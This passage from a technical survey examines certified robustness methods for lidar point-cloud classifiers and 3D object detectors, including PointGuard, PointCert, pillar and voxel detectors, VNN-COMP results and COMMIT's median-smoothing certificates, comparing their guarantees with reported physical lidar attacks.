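PointGuard cannot compute the true vote shares exactly because there are too many possible subsets. It estimates them from the 10,000 subsets it draws, so the certificate is probabilistic, with a failure probability of 0.01% per cloud.

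### PointCert's disjoint groups

*PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) removed the randomness. It turns each point's coordinates into a text string and applies the hash function MD5, which returns a large, seemingly random integer. It then divides that integer by the number of groups, m, and the remainder decides which group the point joins. A classifier labels every non-empty group, and the label with the most votes wins. Ties go to the label that comes first in a fixed list.

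Each point belongs to exactly one group, so an added or deleted point can change only one vote. Replacing a point can change two, one in the group it leaves and one in the group it joins. If the winner has M₁ votes and the runner-up M₂, the certified number of altered points is

k = (M₁ − M₂ − b)/(2τ), rounded down.

Here τ is 1 for additions or deletions alone and 2 for replacements or any mixture. The term b is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The formula includes a 2 because one changed vote can lower the winner's count by one and raise the runner-up's by one.

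Suppose there are 100 groups, of which 80 vote "car", 10 vote "van" and the rest vote for various other classes. If "car" comes before "van" in the list, the rule gives 70/2 = 35 added or deleted points. This is correct because moving 35 votes from "car" to "van" creates a 45 to 45 tie, which "car" wins, while moving 36 makes "car" lose 44 to 46. If "van" comes first, "car" loses a tie, so the rule gives 69/2 = 34.5, rounded down to 34. For replaced points, the answer is 17 in either case.

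Zhang, Jia and colleagues proved that this rule is also tight. The certificate is deterministic because neither the hash nor the tie-break is random. PointGuard could also be made deterministic by drawing the same subsets every time, but its subsets overlap, so in the worst case one added point could affect all of them. Zhang, Jia and colleagues tried this version and found that its certified accuracy was low.

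PointCert counts a point that moves by even a millimetre as replaced, because the point gets a new hash value and usually joins another group. This matters for real sensors, since a slight shift of every point uses up the whole allowance for changed points, even if the shift is harmless.

Both methods also require that no step before the grouping or sampling depends on the whole cloud. For example, if software first scales each object to fit a unit sphere, one false point far away changes the coordinates of all the others, and neither certificate holds.

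### Certified accuracy

The table gives the results that the two papers state as numbers. All use ModelNet40 objects and a PointNet trained on subsets or groups of points rather than whole clouds. The last row follows from PointCert's rule, which certifies twice as many additions or deletions as replacements for the same vote.

| Method | Points per cloud | Altered points | Share of cloud | Certified accuracy |
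|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGuard | 2,048 | 30 replaced | 1.5% | 69.7% |
| PointGuard | 2,048 | 50 deleted | 2.4% | 73.4% |
| PointGuard | 2,048 | 100 deleted | 4.9% | 64.3% |
| PointGuard | 2,048 | 150 deleted | 7.3% | 53.5% |
| PointCert | 10,000 | 50, any mixture | 0.5% | 79% |
| PointCert | 10,000 | 100 added, or 100 deleted | 1.0% | 79% |

In Liu, Jia and Gong's test, an ordinary PointNet scored 0% when an attack modified 30 points. Zhang, Jia and colleagues found that adding or modifying a single point out of 10,000 can substantially reduce an undefended network's accuracy.

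DUP-Net, an uncertified defence that discards outliers before classifying, kept 76.1%, 67.7% and 57.7% accuracy when one particular attack deleted 50, 100 and 150 points. PointGuard guarantees accuracy only three or four percentage points lower against every possible deletion of the same number of points.

Two of the papers' comparisons report 0% for Gaussian smoothing, but they are less informative than they look because the settings allowed no other result. Both papers assume that a replaced point can move up to 3.46, the diagonal of a cube with edges of length 2. With σ = 0.5 in one paper and 0.25 in the other, smoothing would need far more than 100,000 noisy copies to certify against even one such move.

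Zhang, Jia and colleagues also report 0% for PointGuard at 50 altered points, compared with PointCert's 79%. The 79% is a strong result, but PointGuard's 0% owes much to the subset size they chose. They gave PointGuard subsets of 256 points so that both methods had similar accuracy on unaltered clouds. At that size, PointGuard cannot certify more than 26 replaced points out of 10,000, even if every subset votes the same way. With subsets of 25 points, about the size of each of PointCert's 400 groups, PointGuard could in principle certify about 270 replaced points, compared with at most 100 for PointCert. Zhang, Jia and colleagues report that PointGuard loses much of its accuracy on unaltered clouds when the subsets are very small, and attribute this to its sampling estimates. It is not clear why accuracy should fall so much, given that PointGuard did well with subsets of 16 in its own paper.

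Using more groups reduces the effect of each altered point, but it also leaves fewer points in each group, which lowers accuracy on unaltered clouds. The groups should also be similar in size. A simpler hash based on the average of a point's coordinates made the sizes less even, and certified accuracy fell.

### Three ways to deploy PointCert

A classifier trained on whole objects does poorly on 25 scattered points, so PointCert's guarantee depends on who trains the network and how. Zhang, Jia and colleagues consider a provider who trains the network and a customer who uses it.

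In Scenario I, the provider trains the network on whole point clouds, and the customer applies PointCert to the trained network. This gives the lowest certified accuracy of the three scenarios. In Scenario II, the provider splits the training clouds into groups and trains on those, which gives the highest certified accuracy.

Scenario III is for a customer who cannot have the classifier retrained. The customer puts a second network in front of it that completes the object from the few points in a group. This completion network is trained both to restore the true shape and to produce shapes that the classifier labels correctly. Too much weight on the labels produces shapes that no longer resemble the object. The results fall between those of the other two scenarios, and they are about as good when the provider reveals only the classifier's outputs. In that case, the customer first trains a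 copy of the classifier to imitate those outputs.

PointCert takes up to 0.51 seconds per object. A scanner that turns ten times a second would complete five sweeps in that time.

### What attackers can do to a lidar scan

Physical tests on lidar scanners have altered far more points than these certificates allow. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) collects the counts from earlier hardware studies. One from 2020 injected 140 false points, and later ones reached 4,200 (a figure also given in the 2024 survey *Navigating Threats*) and then 16,000. In another study, 1,000 false points were enough to trigger emergency braking. *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) cites an attack that altered 99% of the points within a horizontal angle of 83 degrees, or about 7,000 points.

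PointCert needs at least two unanimous groups for every false point it tolerates. The next table shows what this would require if each group still held 25 points.

| False points | Groups needed | Points needed on the object |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 280 | 7,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| 4,200 | 8,400 | 210,000 |
| 16,000 | 32,000 | 800,000 |

A KITTI sweep of an entire scene has about 120,000 points. Only the count from 2020 is within reach of a 10,000-point ModelNet40 cloud, and a car on the road must be very close to return 7,000 points.

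The gap between attacks and guarantees is even wider for removal. PointGuard's largest deletion in the table is 7.3% of the cloud. Zhang, Panse and colleagues restate measured removal rates of 97% of the points in a sector 10 degrees wide, 100% at 20 degrees and 90% at 60 degrees. A car 1.8 metres wide fills about 10 degrees of a lidar scanner's view at 10 metres and returns roughly 1,200 points, so a 97% loss would leave about 36. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) reports that physical tests at close range removed every point from a 16-beam scanner's scan.

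A better proof could not close this gap if the network's only input is one sweep. If an attacker removes every return from a car, the sweep may be the same as that of an empty road, and if false points reproduce a car's returns exactly, the sweep is the same as that of a real car. A network given only that sweep must produce the same output whether or not the car is there. Any guarantee against such an attacker therefore requires other data, such as earlier sweeps or readings from another sensor.

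Those extra inputs do not necessarily help. Zhang, Panse and colleagues simulated attacks on nine recent detectors in real driving scenes from the Waymo dataset. When the removal covered 20 degrees, the detectors missed 94% to 100% of the targeted objects. LoGoNet, which also reads camera images, missed nearly all of them, as did most detectors that combine several sweeps. Injecting 500 to 1,000 points in the shape of a parked car produced a matching false box 32% to 54% of the time. These tests count a box as a match only if its IoU with the target is at least 0.7, so some of the "missed" objects may have had a slightly misplaced box.

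### From single objects to full scenes

PointGuard and PointCert both classify single objects with thousands of points. A car 50 metres away returns fewer than 50 points. If PointGuard draws subsets of 16 from 50 points, each point appears in 32% of them. Even with a unanimous vote, it could certify robustness to only one replaced point, one added point or about a dozen deleted points. PointCert could split the 50 points into three groups of about 17, which would protect against at most one added or deleted point and no replaced points. With ten groups it could protect against up to five additions or deletions, but the classifier would have to recognise a car from five points.

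Grouping the whole sweep makes this worse. If PointCert divided 120,000 points among 400 groups, each group would hold 300 points, but seven out of eight groups would contain none of the distant car's 50 returns.

As of December 2026, no published guarantee of this kind appears to cover a detector that takes a full lidar sweep as input. Li, Ma and Yin's 2026 overview of robust point-cloud methods still gives PointGuard as its example of a certified defence. The closest method samples pixels from camera and depth images together, but it certifies which pixels show road, not where the cars are.

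Certifying the object classifier alone would not be enough either, because both methods start from a cloud that someone has already cut out of the scene. On a car, the detector has to cut it out, and false or missing points can change which region it selects or whether it finds an object.

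## Voxel and pillar detectors

VoxelNet, SECOND and PointPillars find objects in a whole lidar sweep, so a proof about one of them would cover object detection, which PointGuard and PointCert leave out. Huang and colleagues have a certificate for SECOND, but it relies on randomized smoothing. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a deterministic certificate that covers every step of a voxel or pillar detector, from the moved input points to the final boxes. Verifiers can already handle most of the operations in these networks. The obstacles are the size of the input and the steps that sort points into cells, skip empty cells and remove duplicate boxes.

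### From points to boxes

Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026) trace the development of voxel and pillar detectors in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*. VoxelNet, SECOND and PointPillars go through the same stages but use different convolutions. VoxelNet runs 3D convolutions over a grid of voxels, SECOND uses sparse convolutions that skip empty space, and PointPillars turns the point cloud into a flat image of pillars, which needs only 2D convolutions.

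| Stage | What the detector does | Does bound propagation apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Cell assignment | Rounds each point's coordinates to find its cell | Only if no point can change cells |
| Point cap | Drops points from crowded cells | Only if the choice is not random |
| Cell encoding | Turns the points in each cell into one list of features | Yes, but with millions of ReLUs per sweep |
| Convolution | Combines the features of neighbouring cells | Yes if dense; if sparse, only for a fixed set of occupied cells |
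| Box regression | Computes scores, positions and sizes | Yes, at little cost |
| Non-maximum suppression | Discards boxes that overlap a higher-scoring one | Not directly |

The cell encoder in VoxelNet and PointPillars is a small PointNet, so the relaxations for ReLUs and max pooling apply here too. PointPillars computes 64 features per point, so a KITTI sweep of 120,000 points involves up to 7.7 million ReLUs before the first convolution, over five times as many as in PointNet with a 1,024-point cloud.

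### A point that changes cells

For a grid that starts at x₀ and has cells of width s, a point with coordinate x falls into cell number

i = ⌊(x − x₀)/s⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. PointPillars uses pillars 16 centimetres wide on KITTI. Suppose a border lies at x = 0 and a point lies 2 centimetres to its left, at x = −2. If the point may move by 5 centimetres, it can be anywhere from −7 to +3, so it can leave the left pillar and enter the right one.

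When a point crosses the border from the left pillar to the right one, several things change at once. The encoder receives each point's offset from the centre of its pillar, which jumps from +8 to −8 centimetres at the border. It also receives each point's offset from the average position in its pillar. If the left pillar holds two other points, at −8 and −14, the average there moves from −8 to −11, which changes the features of both points even though they have not moved. If the right pillar was empty, it is now occupied.

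A verifier can bound the rounding, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists PyRAT as a tool that does so. But the detector uses the cell number to decide where in the grid to write the point's features, so knowing that the number is 7 or 8 does not bound the contents of either cell. The same step hampers attackers. According to Chandorkar and colleagues, standard gradient attacks ignore it because it is not differentiable, and they often produce noise that the encoder filters out.

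The rest of the encoder is an ordinary network once the assignment of points to cells is fixed. A verifier could therefore check each assignment separately, but there are up to 2^m assignments if m points can each reach two cells. A point near a corner can reach four pillars or eight voxels, which raises the number further.

A car's flat surfaces make m large. The back of a car 10 metres ahead returns about 1,200 points, all at nearly the same distance. If that surface lies 2 centimetres from a pillar border, all of them can cross it, giving 2^1200 (more than 10^361) possible assignments of points to pillars. If points are spread evenly over the pillars, 86% can change pillars when each coordinate may shift by 5 centimetres, and 23% can when it may shift by 1 centimetre.

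Rotation is much easier in this respect because all the points move together. As the angle increases, the assignment changes only when a point crosses a border. Rotating the 1,200 points by up to 1 degree either way about the car's centre moves each along a path of at most 9 centimetres, which would typically produce fewer than 1,000 crossings. A verifier could split the range of angles at those crossings and analyse each piece with a fixed assignment, much as 3DCertify splits its ranges.

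### Enclosing every assignment

For independent shifts, one sound approach avoids listing the assignments. It treats each point as possibly present in every cell it can reach. A point is certain to be in a cell if its whole range lies there, and possible if only part of it does. After max pooling, each feature of the cell satisfies

largest lower limit of the certain points ≤ feature ≤ largest upper limit of all certain and possible points.

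If no point is certain to lie in a cell, the cell may be empty, so its lower limit is 0, the value the detector gives to empty cells. The limits for each point must allow for changes in its offsets. The average position always lies between the smallest and largest coordinates that the points can take within the cell.

Suppose the moving point has a feature value of 0.9 in either pillar, and the two fixed points have 0.4 and 0.2. The left pillar's feature A then lies in [0.4, 0.9] and the right pillar's feature B in [0, 0.9]. If the network keeps its answer as long as

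A + B − 0.8

is positive, the answer is safe. The result is 0.1 with the point on the left and 0.5 with the point on the right. The enclosure gives a lower limit of 0.4 + 0 − 0.8 = −0.4, so the proof fails. It fails because the enclosure includes a case in which the point is in neither pillar.

If all 1,200 points on the back of the car can cross the same border between two rows of pillars, none of them is certain to be in either row. The enclosure then includes a scene in which both rows are empty and the car is missing. To pass a test that includes this scene, a detector would have to report cars on an empty road.

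A tighter method would also require each point to be in exactly one cell and search over the uncertain points, much as Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska's graph verifier searches over uncertain links. Its worst-case running time would still be exponential.

The cap on points per cell also complicates certification. VoxelNet keeps at most 35 points in a voxel for car detection, and PointPillars keeps at most 100 in a pillar. Both choose the points at random, so the same sweep can produce different outputs, and a deterministic proof requires a fixed selection rule. Even with a fixed rule, a point that enters a full cell can displace one that has not moved. If a cell could contain q points and the cap is T, it drops at most q − T of them. By the bound for deleted points, the lower limit of each feature is then the (q − T + 1)-th largest lower limit among the points certain to be in the cell.

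### What sparse convolution does to the enclosure

An ordinary convolution computes weighted sums, so it adds no discontinuity of its own, but it does spread uncertainty. With a 3 × 3 × 3 filter and a stride of one, one uncertain voxel affects 27 voxels after one layer and 343 after three.

Sparse convolution also makes the set of computed cells depend on the input. Its plain form computes an output wherever at least one cell under the filter is occupied. A stricter variant, submanifold convolution, does so only where the central cell is occupied. SECOND uses both forms, and each leaves the output at exactly zero in the cells it doesn't compute.

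Suppose the weighted sum at an output cell lies between 1.5 and 2.5, but the cell might not be computed. The output is then either zero or in that range. A single interval covering both cases must also include the values between 0 and 1.5, so it grows from [1.5, 2.5] to [0, 2.5].

The enclosure also occupies more cells than the original cloud. If each coordinate can shift by up to 5 centimetres, a point can reach an average of 2.6 pillars that are 16 centimetres wide, or 18 voxels of 5 × 5 × 10 centimetres, a common size in newer detectors. Neighbouring points share many of these cells, but the verifier still loses much of the efficiency of sparse convolution.

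Software support is another problem, though probably a smaller one. Agate, a new tool in the 2026 competition, could not handle operations whose output shape depends on the input, such as listing the occupied cells. A verifier can avoid this by computing the whole grid and multiplying each cell by 0 or 1. VoxelNet's grid for cars has 10 × 400 × 352 cells with 128 features each, or about 180 million values. Storing an upper and a lower limit for each value takes 1.4 gigabytes, which fits on one graphics card. CROWN's tighter limits would require a backward pass for every uncertain ReLU, which would take far more computation.

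PointPillars uses dense convolutions, so it avoids the sparse stage and is the most promising of the three detectors for a deterministic proof. Newer designs are less suited to such a proof. Chandorkar and colleagues note that some later pillar detectors switched to sparse convolutions and that the strongest recent detectors use transformers to predict the boxes. The transformers in VNN-COMP have only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and their designers simplified them to make verification easier.

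### Boxes and non-maximum suppression

Box regression is simple to bound because smooth formulas convert the detector's outputs to a box. These outputs are typically a score, a shift of the box's centre, the logarithms of its width and length, and its direction.

Several cells usually detect the same car, so the detector applies non-maximum suppression. It keeps the box with the highest score, discards every box whose IoU with it exceeds a set threshold, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. If two overlapping boxes have scores of 0.90 and 0.89, a tiny change can reverse their order and replace one box with the other.

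Cheng (2020), in *Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems*, showed how non-maximum suppression can break a guarantee. Even if a proof establishes that one box always contains the car, a neighbouring cell may produce a higher-scoring box that misses part of the car, and non-maximum suppression would then keep the wrong one. Cheng replaced this step with "non-max-inclusion", which merges the overlapping boxes into one that contains them all. In a preliminary test on KITTI, a single car could produce up to 20 boxes, and the merged box could be 60% wider and 30% longer than the best single box. A car 1.8 metres wide and 4.5 metres long would then appear to be 2.9 by 5.9 metres.

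It may be possible to keep the standard algorithm by proving more about the boxes. A box whose score always passes the threshold can be removed only if a higher-scoring box that overlaps it remains. If the verifier proves that this box and every box that could overlap it enough to remove it are accurate, an accurate box always remains. This rules out missed cars. To rule out false detections as well, the verifier would have to bound the score of every empty output cell, and PIXOR, the detector in Cheng's work, has 35,000 output cells.

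### The closest result for a grid detector

Cheng's work also comes closest to a deterministic certificate for a detector of this type. PIXOR divides the scene into cells 10 centimetres wide and feeds 800 × 700 × 36 values, about 20 million, into a 2D convolutional network. Cheng applied interval arithmetic only to the last three layers. Each feature entering those layers may change by up to Ξ, and a special training loss is zero only if, for every such change, the score stays on the correct side of the detection threshold and the box's measurements stay within a set tolerance of the true ones.

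Cheng also calculated how far a planner must enlarge the box to be sure it contains the car. If the centre can be wrong by 10 centimetres in each direction, every side has to move outwards by more than 14 centimetres, plus an allowance for errors in angle and size.

With Ξ = 0.001 and a tolerance of 0.01, Cheng found that some ordinarily trained networks had zero loss on a 30 by 30 metre area in front of the car. However, the guarantee covers changes to internal features, not to lidar points. One point that crosses a cell border can change an input value completely, and the proof does not show that the features would then change by less than 0.001. The guarantee also applies only to scenes in the training data.

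The printed code is also flawed. It bounds two of the three layers correctly, but computes the final outputs once from all the lower limits and once from all the upper limits, which is unsound when a weight is negative. If an output is the difference between two features that each lie in [0, 1], the code gives 0 both times, while the true range is [−1, 1]. The loss can therefore be zero even if some permitted change breaks the guarantee. Bounding the output layer the same way as the other two would fix this, but the reported zeros don't show that the guarantee holds until someone recomputes them.

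### How large the verified networks are

VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools, best shows what general-purpose verifiers can handle. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven tools. The table shows the results for the winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines CROWN's bounds with a search that splits hard cases. A question counts as solved if the tool finds a proof or a valid counterexample.

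| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that may vary | Proofs | Counterexamples | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image generators with distance estimators | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 9 | 12 | 21 |
| MetaRoom image classifiers | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 94 | 5 | 100 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 200 |

The number of inputs that can vary appears to be a bigger obstacle than the number of parameters. The tool solved every question about the image generators, the largest of which has 68 million parameters, because only five inputs could vary. PointPillars and SECOND have only a few million parameters, about as many as the CIFAR-100 networks. But a KITTI sweep has 480,000 input values, including reflection strengths, or 156 times as many as a CIFAR-100 image.

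The MetaRoom images are made by projecting a dense 3D point cloud of a room onto a camera that moves slightly. The high success rate on these images depends on the camera movements being very small, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. The CIFAR-100 questions are harder than a random selection because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed them, removed those that plain CROWN could already prove.

Another tool, NNV, reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 questions, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29 of the same 200, so at least 19 questions must have both a reported proof and a counterexample. For large networks, NNV can use a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the conflict.

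The competition also includes networks with larger inputs. VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, takes 150,528 input values, although some of its questions allow only one pixel to change. A network from Collins Aerospace has 1.8 million parameters and 1.2 million inputs. PIXOR's grid is about 17 times the size of the Collins input. Both VGG16 and the Collins network, which has six questions, remain benchmarks in 2026, but their size alone doesn't show that a tool can solve them. None of the 30 benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues list for 2026 appears to take a point cloud as input.

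The closest benchmark to a lidar detector is a reduced version of YOLO, a camera-based object detector, that takes images of only 52 × 52 pixels. The property to prove is that at least one box in the network's raw output, before non-maximum suppression, still identifies the object with enough confidence.

Training for certification may help detectors, as it helped PointNet, but it does not remove the computational problem. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers to be certifiable and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. About 5% of all runs were still undecided after 1,000 seconds, and for one network 14% were.

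A different approach is to build networks with a known Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) uses such networks to certify camera images of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels in under 0.1 seconds each. The same idea could cover a detector's convolutions, but not the assignment of points to cells. An arbitrarily small shift can move a point into another cell, so that step has no finite Lipschitz constant.

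### Video networks and small lidar controllers

According to Ladner and colleagues, the latest version of NNV extends its set-based method to networks that read video. This extension is relevant to the 3D convolutions in VoxelNet because a convolution over video frames has the same mathematical form as one over a voxel grid. However, a video's pixels stay in fixed positions and only their values change, so a proof using this method would start after the lidar points are assigned to voxels.

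Other work verifies small networks that take lidar distances as input without converting them to a grid. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (2018) gives a method for proving that a robot stays safe when a neural network steers it from lidar readings. It models how the readings depend on the robot's position relative to known obstacles. One solver picks which ReLUs are active, and another checks whether that choice is consistent with the network's weights, the robot's motion and the lidar model. The method covers the physical process that produces the scan, which the point-cloud certificates leave out. But it needs a model of the robot's surroundings, and it verifies a controller rather than a detector that must find unknown cars.

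In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues studied a parking controller that reads 305 lidar distances, 61 from each of five successive frames. They used the verifier Marabou on three scenes from the CARLA simulator and ruled out six dangerous combinations of steering, throttle and braking. However, each scene appears to be a single recorded input, for which running the network once would give the same answer, and they leave ranges of inputs to future work. They tested noise by sampling it 1,000 times at each level, so neither these results nor the Marabou results are certificates. In one scene, up to 11% of the noise samples led to a dangerous action.

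### How these detectors fail in tests

Chandorkar and colleagues attacked four detectors by shifting, adding or removing points. The table shows their results for cars in nuScenes, a driving dataset recorded with a 32-beam lidar. Average precision is a score from 0 to 100 that falls with both missed and false detections. The last three columns give the relative loss of average precision.

| Detector | Cells | Average precision, all classes, no attack | Shifted points | Added points | Removed points |
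|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | Voxels | 58.0 | 65.5% | 3.9% | 15.1% |
| FocalFormer3D | Voxels | 70.5 | 38.9% | 7.8% | 20.6% |
| PillarNeSt | Pillars | 66.9 | 20.2% | 32.2% | 24.6% |
| PointPillars | Pillars | 35.9 | 10.0% | 85.4% | 25.9% |

Shifting points did the most damage to the voxel detectors, while adding points did the most damage to PointPillars. The gap between voxel and pillar detectors under shifts was even wider on Waymo, which was recorded with 64 beams. The two voxel detectors lost 91.0% and 88.5% of their average precision for cars there, while PillarNeSt lost 18.6% and PointPillars lost 9.4%.

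Chandorkar and colleagues suggest that the voxel detectors rely too heavily on fine details of shape, while coarser pillars hide small shifts but are vulnerable to extra points. Cell borders may also matter, because a vertical shift can move a point into another voxel but not into another pillar, which extends over the full height of the scene. The tests do not isolate this effect, because the detectors also differ in their other layers and training. PointPillars starts from a much lower score, so its small relative loss under shifts does not make it the best detector after the attack.

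No sound method, even one with perfect bounds, could certify the detections that these attacks destroyed. For shifts of the same size, the attacks therefore leave more detections that a verifier might certify for a pillar detector than for CenterPoint.

Chandorkar and colleagues found that, for attacks that shifted points, cars and other objects within 20 metres of the scanner were about as vulnerable as those between 35 and 50 metres away, even though closer objects return more points.

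## Certifying camera-lidar detectors when the car ahead turns or moves

COMMIT, the method of Huang and colleagues, certifies complete detectors, including SECOND and three camera-lidar fusion networks. It smooths each detector and needs only the detector's outputs, so voxel borders, empty cells and non-maximum suppression do not complicate the certification. But the guarantee applies to the smoothed detector, is probabilistic, and depends on an unproved assumption about how the simulated scenes change.

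### One number changes both inputs

When the car ahead turns, its outline in the camera image and its lidar returns both change. COMMIT describes both inputs with a single number z, the car's angle in one set of tests and its distance in the other. The perturbation set contains the matching image and point cloud for each z in a range. Separate perturbation sets for the two sensors would include impossible pairs, such as an image of a car turned left with a point cloud of the same car turned right.

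Huang and colleagues certify that, over that range, the detector reports a car with at least a given confidence, usually 0.8, and that the predicted box overlaps the true one with at least a given IoU. The confidence certificate uses the highest-scoring box labelled as a car, wherever that box lies, so it does not guarantee that the detector has located the car correctly.

### Median smoothing with separate noise for each sensor

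COMMIT uses median smoothing, which Chiang and colleagues introduced for object detection in 2020. It makes many copies of the input, adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σx to every pixel value and σp to every lidar coordinate. It then runs the detector on each copy and takes the median of the confidence score and of each box coordinate. The median replaces the vote that works for class labels, because scores and coordinates rarely take exactly the same value twice.

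Suppose the car turns slightly from an angle at which the simulator has already produced the scene. Let Mx be the largest change this can cause in the image, measured as a Euclidean length over all pixel values, and let Mp be the same for the lidar coordinates. Dividing each sensor's values by its own σ gives all the noise a standard deviation of 1. By Pythagoras, the combined change is then at most

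s = √(Mx²/σx² + Mp²/σp²).

Gaussian noise limits the effect of such a change. If a share r of the noisy copies scores below some value before the turn, the share afterwards is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(r) + s). To find a value that the new median cannot fall below, COMMIT therefore goes down to the percentile

q = Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.5) − s) = Φ(−s)

of the scores at the original angle.

Suppose σx = σp = 0.25, the image changes by 0.075 and the lidar changes by 0.1. Dividing each change by its σ gives 0.3 and 0.4, so s = √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, and Φ(−0.5) is 0.309. If the 31st percentile of the scores at the original angle is 0.82, the median stays at 0.82 or higher throughout the small turn. The method has to use the 16th percentile when s = 1 and the 2nd when s = 2.

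Pixel values and lidar coordinates have different units, so each has its own noise level. In the experiments, however, Huang and colleagues used the same level for both, 0.25 for turning cars and 0.5 for moving cars, so they never tested the benefit of choosing them separately. If the lidar coordinates are in metres, even 0.25 is more than ten times the 2-centimetre accuracy of the KITTI scanner. The team trained the detectors on noisy data so that they could cope with this.

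### Covering the whole range

To cover every angle from −30 to +30 degrees, COMMIT splits the range into 600 pieces of 0.1 degrees. It simulates the scene at the lower end of each piece, runs the detector on 1,000 noisy copies and computes a lower limit for the median confidence within the piece. The lowest of the 600 limits holds for the whole range. This takes 600,000 detector runs for one scene. For distances between 10 and 15 metres, COMMIT uses 500 pieces of 1 centimetre.

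The procedure is therefore suited to use before deployment, when engineers can simulate a scene at every step. A car on the road cannot produce images of the vehicle ahead at 600 other angles, and a certificate for one simulated scene does not apply to the real scene the car encounters.

The 1,000 copies give only an estimate of each percentile, so the method needs a safety margin. Huang and colleagues set the overall confidence at 95% and divide the remaining 5% among the pieces. In the example with s = 0.5, the 309th-lowest of the 1,000 scores would estimate the required percentile, but a sound limit at this confidence is roughly the 254th-lowest. If the 95% applies to each scene, as the pseudocode implies, the expected number of invalid certificates among 62 scenes could be as high as about three. The smoothing certificates for PointNet allowed a failure probability of only 0.1% per object.

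The printed pseudocode computes this margin incorrectly. It uses α both as the failure probability it divides among the pieces and as the confidence level for selecting a score. With α = 5%, following it literally would select roughly the 364th-lowest score, which is probably above the required percentile and so not a safe lower limit. The error may exist only in the printed version. Huang and colleagues promised to release their code, but no public copy appears to exist as of December 2026.

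### A lower bound on the IoU

COMMIT describes a box by seven numbers: three for its centre, three for its size and one for its direction. The percentile argument gives a lower and an upper bound on each number. COMMIT must then find the lowest IoU that any box within those bounds could have.

The IoU is smallest when the shared volume is small and the combined volume is large, so COMMIT bounds the two separately, using the smallest permitted box for the shared volume and the largest for the combined volume. To bound the shared volume, it first works in the view from above and draws a convex shape around every position and direction that a box of the given size could take. Any part of the box outside the true box must lie within this shape. Subtracting the area of the shape outside the true box from the area of the box therefore gives a lower limit on the overlap area. Multiplying this limit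 by the smallest possible overlap in height gives a lower limit on the shared volume.

The result is sound but can be very loose. Suppose the size, height and direction are known exactly for a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide. The centre may be wrong by 0.5 metres lengthwise and 0.2 metres sideways, in either direction. In the worst case, the box overlaps the true one over 4.0 × 1.6 = 6.4 square metres, and the IoU is

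6.4/(8.1 + 8.1 − 6.4) = 0.65.

The shape that contains all the possible boxes measures 5.5 × 2.2 = 12.1 square metres, of which 4.0 lie outside the true box. COMMIT's limit on the overlap is therefore 8.1 − 4.0 = 4.1 square metres, which gives

4.1/(8.1 + 8.1 − 4.1) = 0.34.

A certificate for an IoU of 0.5 would fail, even though every possible box has an IoU of at least 0.65. The bound is low because the enclosing shape includes errors to the front, back, left and right at once, while a real box can be shifted in only one direction.

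The published argument for the IoU certificate also does not establish the stated 95% confidence. The certificate needs 14 limits to hold at the same time, a lower and an upper one for each of the seven numbers, but the pseudocode gives each limit the full failure allowance for its piece. Adding up these allowances leaves a guaranteed confidence of only 30%. The true confidence is probably much higher, because the errors are likely to overlap.

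### The simulated scenes

Huang and colleagues built 62 scenarios for turning and 62 for moving in the CARLA simulator, each with one car ahead of the vehicle that carries the sensors. They varied the car's colour and the presence of buildings and pedestrians. All the scenarios come from 15 places in one simulated town, and four of those places account for 40 of the 62. The training data come from the same town, so the tests do not measure how the detectors would perform in another town.

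They chose 30 degrees because cars changing lanes usually turn by less than that. The distance range starts at 10 metres because the detectors always located closer cars accurately, and it ends at 15 metres because all the detectors performed much worse by that distance. A lack of lidar data is unlikely to explain the drop, since the back of a car still returns about 500 points at 15 metres, by the earlier estimate for the KITTI scanner.

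The camera images are only 64 × 87 pixels. Small images make certification easier because Mx adds up the changes over all pixels. Doubling the resolution in both directions quadruples the number of pixels and roughly doubles Mx for the same visible change.

The detectors combine the sensors in different ways:

- MonoCon uses a single camera image.
- SECOND uses only lidar.
- CLOCs uses late fusion. It runs SECOND on the lidar data and the image detector Faster R-CNN on the camera image, then combines their candidate detections.
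- FocalsConv uses image features inside its sparse voxel network, which is intermediate fusion.
- MVX-Net, which Huang and colleagues added in the version published at the AAAI conference in 2025, also uses intermediate fusion.

All five detectors reached 100% average precision on the noise-free simulated test frames. On KITTI's moderately difficult cars, MonoCon scores 19% and the others score between 78% and 86%, so the simulated scenes are much easier than real ones.

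### Results for a turning car

The table gives the share of the 62 scenarios that Huang and colleagues certified with noise of 0.25.

| Detector | Sensors | Range | Confidence ≥ 0.8 | Confidence ≥ 0.5 | IoU ≥ 0.3 | IoU ≥ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | ±20° | 75.8% | 95.2% | 6.5% | 0% |
| MonoCon | Camera | ±30° | 75.8% | 91.9% | 0% | 0% |
| SECOND | Lidar | ±20° | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
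| SECOND | Lidar | ±30° | 0% | 62.9% | 11.3% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | ±20° | 50.0% | 67.7% | 98.4% | 69.4% |
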